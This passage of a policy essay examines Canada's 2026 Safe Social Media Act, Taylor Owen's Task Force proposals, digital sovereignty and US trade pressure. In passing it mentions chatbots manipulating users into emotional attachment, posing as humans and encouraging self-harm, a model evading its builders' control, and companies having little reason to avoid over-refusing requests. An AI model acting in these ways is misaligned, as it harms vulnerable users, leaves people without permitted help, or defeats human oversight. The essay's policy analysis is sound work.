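By digital sovereignty, the government usually means infrastructure: data centres, computing power and Canadian firms such as Cohere. In September 2025 Carney announced plans for a sovereign cloud, meaning computing services under Canadian control. Solomon has called digital sovereignty "the most pressing policy and democratic issue of our time" (*Canada's digital sovereignty debate overlooks software risks*, QOSHE, 2026).

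In his Task Force report, Owen says sovereignty requires governance as well as infrastructure, because foreign platforms, foreign rules and shareholder interests largely determine what happens to Canadians online. An article in Policy Options similarly describes the power to make and enforce rules in the national interest as an essential part of sovereignty.

A chatbot can run on Canadian servers and still encourage a teenager to self-harm, and a Canadian company has many of the same commercial incentives as an American one. Michael Geist, who disagrees with Owen about much of online safety law, also calls Ottawa's focus on infrastructure spending misplaced in *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty* (2025).

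But regulation can't do everything that infrastructure does. Microsoft has pledged $7.5 billion over two years for AI infrastructure in Canada and promised to defend the country's digital sovereignty. According to the article QOSHE carried, Microsoft executives have acknowledged under oath that they cannot keep that promise. American law can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and no Canadian online safety law would change that. A government that wants to keep its tax records away from foreign courts needs a provider those courts can't compel, so Solomon is right that ownership matters here.

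### The article of April 2025

Owen connected regulation to sovereignty before Solomon became AI minister. Three weeks before the 2025 election, he and Helen Hayes argued in The Globe and Mail that Canada's failure to regulate its digital space had become a national security problem. In *How the next government can protect Canada’s information ecosystem* (Owen and Hayes, 2025), they wrote that the lack of regulation had left Canadians vulnerable to "American antagonism", foreign interference, radicalisation and unreliable information. They pointed out that Canadians now saw the United States as a greater foreign threat than China or Russia.

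McGill University's *Taylor Owen and Helen A. Hayes on Protecting Canada's Digital Sovereignty* (2025) describes their proposed Tech Accountability and Sovereignty Act, which would combine the main parts of the abandoned bills on online harms, AI and cybersecurity in a single, focused law. Combining them would have addressed Owen's complaint that departments were writing conflicting rules but would also have repeated C-63's mistake of putting too much into one bill.

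The national security argument is also in tension with Owen's product safety argument. His bookshelf comparison treats online safety as ordinary product safety, with rules that would apply to companies from any country. Canada could tell Washington that such a law isn't aimed at American firms. It would be harder for Canada to say that about a law that has "Sovereignty" in its title and is presented as a response to American hostility.

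### The case for holding back

Solomon worried that heavy regulation would drive away companies and capital. Schwanen (2025), in *The Timidity Danger in AI Regulation*, gives the economic reasoning in more detail. Daniel Schwanen is senior vice-president of the C.D. Howe Institute, an economic think tank in Toronto, but the view is his own, not the institute's. He argues that Canada has spent heavily on AI research and talent expecting growth to follow, when causation runs the other way, because talented people and intellectual property go where they can benefit from growth. If rules make it hard to experiment in Canada, the country will have paid to train people who build their companies elsewhere.

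Schwanen wants regulators to prevent "clearly spelled out harms" to privacy, reputation, competition and security, including deepfakes and AI systems that collude to fix prices. But he opposes a precautionary approach that tries to predict who will cause which harms and how. In an earlier version for the Financial Post, *Canada's AI strategy needs to avoid excessive precaution*, he recommended regulating by principles, as Canada does with its banks.

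A duty to reduce specified harms is close to that, since it lets each company decide how. Schwanen's objection would apply more to detailed rules for chatbot behaviour, or to a regulator that demanded ever longer assessments before a product could launch.

Capital flight is also a weaker objection to consumer safety law than to rules on AI research. Under C-63, a Toronto startup that moved to Texas would still have had to follow the same rules to serve Canadians, so it would have gained little by moving.

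However, a foreign company can decide not to serve Canada or to leave a feature out. Meta, for example, blocked news links on its platforms in Canada after Parliament passed a law requiring it to pay publishers. Geist (2025) thinks Ottawa has tended to overestimate the Canadian market's appeal and underestimate the risks of costly regulation. In 2026 he argued that Canada had missed the sovereignty threat of being locked out of the most advanced AI.

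This partly supports the idea that a country without an AI industry has little to govern, because a government with no domestic alternative is in a poor position to enforce its rules when a foreign supplier threatens to leave. Such a country can still regulate foreign products, though. Countries that make no cars set safety standards for them, and most of the products Owen worries about come from American companies. If the government creates the regulator Owen wants, money for Cohere and for Canadian data centres could strengthen it by providing a domestic alternative.

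### Pressure from Washington

Canada has already given up one digital policy under American pressure. In 2020 it proposed a digital services tax of 3 per cent on large technology companies' revenue from online marketplaces, advertising, social media and the sale of user data. It withdrew the tax on 29 June 2025, hours before the first payments were due. Carney and his finance minister said this would let negotiations with the United States advance, according to *Canada's Digital Tax Policy* (2025) from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. Geist put the lost revenue at $7 billion.

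The tax is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a safety law. It took money directly from American companies and applied retroactively. Tony Porter, a researcher who spoke to The Wire Report (2025), thought this probably made it a higher priority for the Trump administration than the online harms act or Canada's laws on streaming and news. A safety law could also cost companies money, but mostly when they failed to comply.

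American objections have since broadened. In April 2026 Geist reported that the annual US list of trade barriers included, for the first time, Canada's efforts to gain more control over its own data. That August, President Trump announced a three-day pause on new tariffs that were about to take effect and claimed there was a deal. The US trade representative said the deal would include "digital trade alignment", which Geist thought could have significant implications for Canadian digital policy.

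Canada therefore cannot decide alone whether safety rules are a trade matter. Ottawa can write a law that treats Canadian and foreign companies equally and call it consumer protection, but Washington can still respond with a tariff. The infrastructure version of sovereignty is also exposed, because the 2026 list of complaints includes rules that keep data in Canada. A government that avoided online safety law to protect its trade talks might still face US objections to its sovereign cloud.

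The Broadbent Institute, a progressive think tank, published an open letter arguing that Canada must not delay "for fear of White House reaction" and should put a sovereignty framework into law. The argument for moving early is that a law in force is harder to bargain away than a plan. The digital services tax counts against this argument, because Canada bargained it away after Parliament had passed it.

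### Facts and priorities

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers could find out whether businesses adopt more AI under a safety law, and whether AI companies keep products out of medium-sized countries that regulate them. How the US government would react is also a factual question, but Canada may have to pass a law to find out, and the answer could change with the next president.

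Even with better evidence, people would still disagree about what adoption is for. If a law reduced chatbot use by a tenth, mainly because companies stopped offering simulated romance to teenagers, a ministry that measures success by how many people use AI would count that as a loss, while Owen would say the law was working. Trade involves a similar choice, because American tariffs would hurt workers in export industries, while the law would mainly protect children and other people at risk online.

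## What Owen asked for and what the government proposed in 2026

Owen's report to the AI Strategy Task Force, dated 22 January 2026, proposed laws and institutions based on his arguments. In June the government tabled a bill that includes many of them, such as legal duties for chatbot companies. The bill leaves out fraud and adds a minimum age for social media, which has since taken up much of the debate.

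### The Task Force report

Owen wrote the report with Helen Hayes and grouped its recommendations under three priorities, the first of which was citizen safety. He wanted a Digital Safety Commission that could demand data, audit algorithms and issue orders. The European Union makes very large platforms hire independent auditors, but Owen suggested that the Commission could do the audits itself. Companies would assess the risks of an AI system before and after releasing it. They would also study its effects on children, give them private settings by default, and have a protocol for chatbot users in crisis. Owen proposed adding fraud and scams to C-63's list of harms, which would have brought the fake Carney ads under the bill.

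The second priority was the integrity of information. Owen wanted AI content to carry a visible label, plus a watermark or metadata that software could read. Companies would disclose where their training data came from, and researchers would get secure access to data on feeds and chatbots. He also wanted more public support for reliable journalism, though he conceded that policy ideas for this were less developed.

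He called the third priority democratic legitimacy. Under his proposal, people could move their data, including their network of contacts, to a competing service or have it deleted. A human would review important automated decisions about them, and an ombudsperson would hear their complaints. Owen also suggested standing citizens' assemblies on AI policy. Many civil society groups had refused to take part in the consultation he joined, so the government would have benefited from a form of public input that more people accepted.

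Owen wanted to do nearly all of this through amended versions of two dead bills, the Online Harms Act and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. He did not ask the government to revive AIDA. He thought other countries had shown that targeted laws could govern AI well enough, at least at first, and Ottawa already had two drafted. He allowed that they "may at some point fall short and demand stand-alone AI regulation", but gave no test for when that point would come. By then the government would have gained some expertise and had time to consult people properly.

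### A strategy and two bills

The government released its national AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June. Culture minister Marc Miller tabled the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) on 10 June, and Solomon tabled a private-sector privacy bill, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36), on 15 June. Neither bill is a general AI law. In *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada*, the law firm Gowling WLG describes them as groundwork for rules meant to build and maintain public trust.

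By this time the government had accepted Owen's first premise. Voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. This position was quite different from Solomon's warnings about over-regulation a year earlier, although he was talking about AI, not social media.

C-34 keeps the main parts of C-63: a duty to act responsibly, published safety plans and a new regulator. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* puts the maximum penalty at $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, down from 6 per cent in C-63. Criminal fines for the most serious offences could reach $20 million or 5 per cent.

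The chatbot rules are new. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot partly by its ability to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship, romance or therapy. That would take in most general-purpose assistants, since the test is what the system can do and not what its maker advertises. Companies would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot:

- communicates any of the seven kinds of harmful content;
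- passes itself off as a human being or a licensed professional;
- manipulates users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people or from reality;
- encourages suicide, self-harm or serious violence.

If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

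### How much of the list he got

| Owen's request | What C-34 would do |
|---|---|
| Independent regulator | Creates a Digital Safety Commission that can inspect, issue orders and impose penalties |
| Duty to act responsibly | Yes, for social media and chatbots |
| Chatbots in scope | Yes, above a number of users that cabinet will set, or if cabinet designates a smaller one as risky |
| Protection of children | Partly: crisis measures and age checks for pornography, but regulations will set the design features, and there are no child-impact assessments |
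| Researchers' access to data | Partly: accredited organisations can apply, but not for users' posts or chatbot conversations |
| Fraud as a category of harm | No |
| Labelling of AI content | Partly: realistic images, video and audio on social media, under criteria still to come |
| Ombudsperson | No separate office; the Commission supports users, and companies must provide a contact person |
| Data portability and deletion | Not in C-34; Owen wanted these in privacy law, which is the subject of C-36 |
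| Standing citizens' assemblies | No, though the Commission must help interested people take part in its work |

The government's 2026 proposal included most of what Owen wanted on chatbots. Grok's separate app, which C-63 would not have covered, would probably count as a chatbot, and xAI would have to reduce the risk of the app producing sexual deepfakes of real people.

The bill does less about cases like Tumbler Ridge. A chatbot company's safety plan would have to include any criteria for going to the police and the number of reports the company made, but not the number of cases where it considered a report and decided against one, as OpenAI did with the shooter's account. Owen had asked for that information in *Four things to watch out for in the Online Harms Act 2.0*, the original version of his June commentary. Regulations could still require it. The Commission would also have to publish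 guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but Owen had wanted mandatory safety protocols to replace companies' own thresholds.

Geist had predicted that covering chatbots would mean giving up both of C-63's privacy safeguards, but the government gave up only one. The exemption for private messages does not extend to chatbots, but under C-34 operators still do not have to search proactively for harmful content. A chatbot probably could not interrupt a conversation about suicide unless something analysed what the user types. The model that writes the replies could do this, so no employee would need to read along, but the company would still be checking private conversations automatically.

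Owen's idea for research was that "Researchers get depth, the regulator gets the pattern." C-34 would give researchers less depth than that suggests. They could request only data listed in a company's inventory, and the inventories leave out what users post and what they say to a chatbot. This protects privacy, but a researcher who wanted to know whether a chatbot flirts with 14-year-olds would have to pose as a 14-year-old and test it.

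Fraud is the clearest omission from C-34. Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act* notes that the bill covers the same seven categories of harmful content as C-63. A deepfake of Carney selling cryptocurrency might be labelled as synthetic, if the regulations cover it, but the bill would not require Facebook to reduce the number of scam ads. The labelling rule also doesn't apply to AI-written text or require the companies whose tools make the fakes to watermark them.

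### A ban or a pause

Before the government tabled the bill, Owen called outright bans for under-16s blunt, easy to get around and open to legal challenge. Australia's ban had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts in its first weeks, but Reddit and two teenagers were challenging it in court. He also thought parents were right to want something done while they waited for a regulator. He proposed a moratorium that would keep under-16s off a platform only until the company proved its product was safe for them. The company would have to adopt the age-appropriate design he favoured, stop its algorithms from pushing content into minors' accounts, and submit to independent audits.

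Bill C-34 takes a similar approach. Cabinet would name platforms that must keep under-16s from holding accounts, but the Commission could exempt a platform with "adequate safeguards" for children. Owen welcomed the arrangement in The Globe and Mail the day after Miller tabled the bill. According to McGill University's summary of the article, he thought it went further than Australia's ban because platforms could earn young users back, and he called the age limit "the stick" for making platforms design with children in mind.

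However, the bill leaves out several of his conditions. It does not define adequate safeguards, and cabinet may set criteria but doesn't have to. Owen wanted to prohibit companies from demanding photo ID, while C-34 only limits what they can do with the information and requires them to destroy it afterwards. He also wanted stronger privacy protection for young people's data in place by the time the law took effect, but that now depends on a separate bill.

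Age checks are the hard part of either version. In an Australian trial that Owen cites, the best face-scanning systems were off by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average, too imprecise to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Owen prefers zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can confirm someone is over a certain age without revealing who they are. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, his testimony to the House of Commons heritage committee on 1 December, Geist (2026) argued that tens of millions of Canadians might have to prove their age. He also rejected the comparison with a product that regulators take off the market until it is safe, because these services would stay on the market for everyone above the age limit.

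The time needed to set up the regulator makes this worse. In the October House debate, Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited government estimates that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work, as Geist reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). One Liberal MP defended the bill as an "earned exemption model", but nobody can earn an exemption until the Commission exists. The Commission is also supposed to judge whether the age checks are adequate.

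Emily Laidlaw told the committee to delay the age limit until the Commission can review safety plans and grant exemptions, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Cabinet could delay the limit without an amendment, because it applies only to platforms that cabinet names in regulations. Geist would go further, replacing the age limit with safety standards in the Act and restricting young people's access only on platforms that fail to meet them.

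Both proposals would leave children on today's products for longer, which Owen wanted to avoid. But he favoured a moratorium over a ban because companies could end a moratorium by improving their products. Until someone can lift the restriction, it works like the ban he criticised. Laidlaw's order of events fits Owen's reasoning better than the government's.

The role of parents is another difficulty. France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar law in August 2026, partly because it gave parents no say. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that C-34 violates parents' Charter right to make fundamental decisions about their children's upbringing. Owen is sceptical of broad exceptions for parental consent, because children easily get around them and because the exceptions do the most harm to children in unsafe homes.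 Those are good reasons, but a Canadian court, though not bound by the French ruling, might still want parents to have a role.

### A regulator with fifty decisions to make

Owen's doubts about the regulator were mostly about staffing, and he complained that C-63 had said almost nothing about how to recruit the right people. Britain's Ofcom hired around 350 people for online safety, some of them from senior jobs at Meta, Microsoft and Google. Normal federal pay scales would not attract people like that, so Owen suggested letting the Commission hire outside those scales, perhaps as the Bank of Canada does. He also wanted the Commission to have offices across the country and to be able to grow with its workload.

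Staffing matters even more because C-34 leaves so much to be decided later. Geist counted 50 key decisions left to cabinet (19) and the Commission (31), including which platforms the law covers, what design features they must build for children and what qualifies for an exemption. The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* objects that cabinet will choose the platforms at its discretion and without debate.

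One MP replied in the House that settling all these issues would take a 1,500-page bill, which Geist found implausible. Owen gives a better answer: a regulator should write the detailed obligations because the products differ and keep changing. This is more convincing for rules on how a chatbot's memory should work for minors than for the conditions that decide whether a 15-year-old can have an Instagram account. C-34 lists forbidden chatbot behaviour in a few lines, so Parliament could do something similar for social media. Laidlaw has suggested wording that would require safety plans to deal with "addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation processes and interactive safeguards".

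Although Geist objects to parts of the bill, he told the committee that it was a strong foundation for holding platforms to account, and he praised both the duty to act responsibly and the duty to protect children through design. He and Owen now agree on more of the bill's core than their February argument over chatbots suggested.

The digital rights group OpenMedia also supports a duty of care, but it wants a more independent Commission. Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the group raised this with the heritage committee in November. The whistleblower rules give some reason for concern. A company employee could write to the Commission about a safety problem and ask it to keep their name confidential. That option could have been useful to the OpenAI employees who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But the Commission could pass the name to the minister if the Act's information-sharing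 rules required it.

Critics also worry that the new Digital Safety Commission will displace the Privacy Commissioner, who had just investigated Grok. Under C-34, the Commission would decide whether age checks adequately protect personal information. It would have to consider privacy rights, and the bill provides for consulting the Privacy Commissioner. But Geist points out that nothing requires a privacy review before the age limit takes effect. Owen's Task Force report had recommended that the two regulators share data and work together, and OpenMedia asks for much the same in *Fix Bill C-34*.

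### Hate speech and amplification

The Conservatives have focused on the definition of hate. C-34 covers content that expresses "detestation or vilification" of people on grounds such as race or religion and is likely to stir up more of it. Material does not qualify just because it offends or humiliates. According to MediaPolicy.ca, the Conservatives want the stricter test from criminal law, which requires hatred to be "intense and extreme".

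The government's defenders reply that C-34 sends nobody to prison and does not require platforms to remove hate speech. Platforms would only have to reduce the risk of users seeing it, for instance by not recommending it. Owen, who also testified, asked Conservative MPs, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?"

The question is a good one about ranking, since platforms already choose what to promote and nobody is entitled to a place at the top of a stranger's feed. But it doesn't address the worry about removal. A company facing a penalty of 3 per cent of its global revenue may find it safer to delete anything doubtful than to argue with the regulator about how far down the feed it should go. C-34 says it does not require measures that unreasonably limit expression, but a company that deletes too much would not be breaking that rule. The chatbot section lacks even this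 sentence, so chatbot companies would have still less reason to worry about refusing too many requests.

### What the bills leave out

C-34 regulates products that the public uses. A company could train a much more capable model and use it only internally without having any duties to the Commission. If it later sold the model to the public as a chatbot, its duties would cover the seven kinds of harmful content and the listed behaviours. These would include giving someone the skills to commit a terrorist attack, but not helping a criminal break into a bank's computers or evading the control of the people who built the system.

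Owen chose this limit deliberately. His slogan was "regulate the harness, not the model", where the harness is the product built around a model. He also wanted the duties tied to a short list of serious harms. This approach was his answer to people who feared that regulation would hold back a young technology. It also suits Canada, because most leading developers are American and Ottawa has far more power over what they sell to Canadians than over how they train their models.

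But a dangerous model can hurt Canadians even if no one sells it in Canada. A footnote in Owen's Task Force report pointed to European rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but C-34 contains no such rules. A Commission that spends its first years on feeds, age checks and companion chatbots will learn a lot about consumer protection, but not necessarily much about testing the most capable systems. If Canada needs the stand-alone AI law that Owen left open as a possibility, it may have to build that testing expertise separately.

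### At committee in December

C-34 went to the heritage committee after the October debate, and the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. Griffin (2026), in *‘Waiting too long’*, reported that some young people were asking for a stronger bill. Miller testified on 1 December. Karadeglija (2026), in *Government open to amending digital safety bill*, reported that Miller was open to "reasonable" amendments but thought the bill already protected free expression. Miller has also talked about extending it to large gaming platforms such as Roblox, which cabinet could do by regulation once the Commission had found a significant risk to children.

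On 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can largely decide which amendments pass. The bill would then need final approval in the Commons and approval by the Senate. MediaPolicy.ca noted that Miller had not said at committee whether he would accept Laidlaw's proposal to spell out what a safety plan must cover, and that Conservative MPs had not asked his officials how they would avoid starting the age limit before the regulator was ready.
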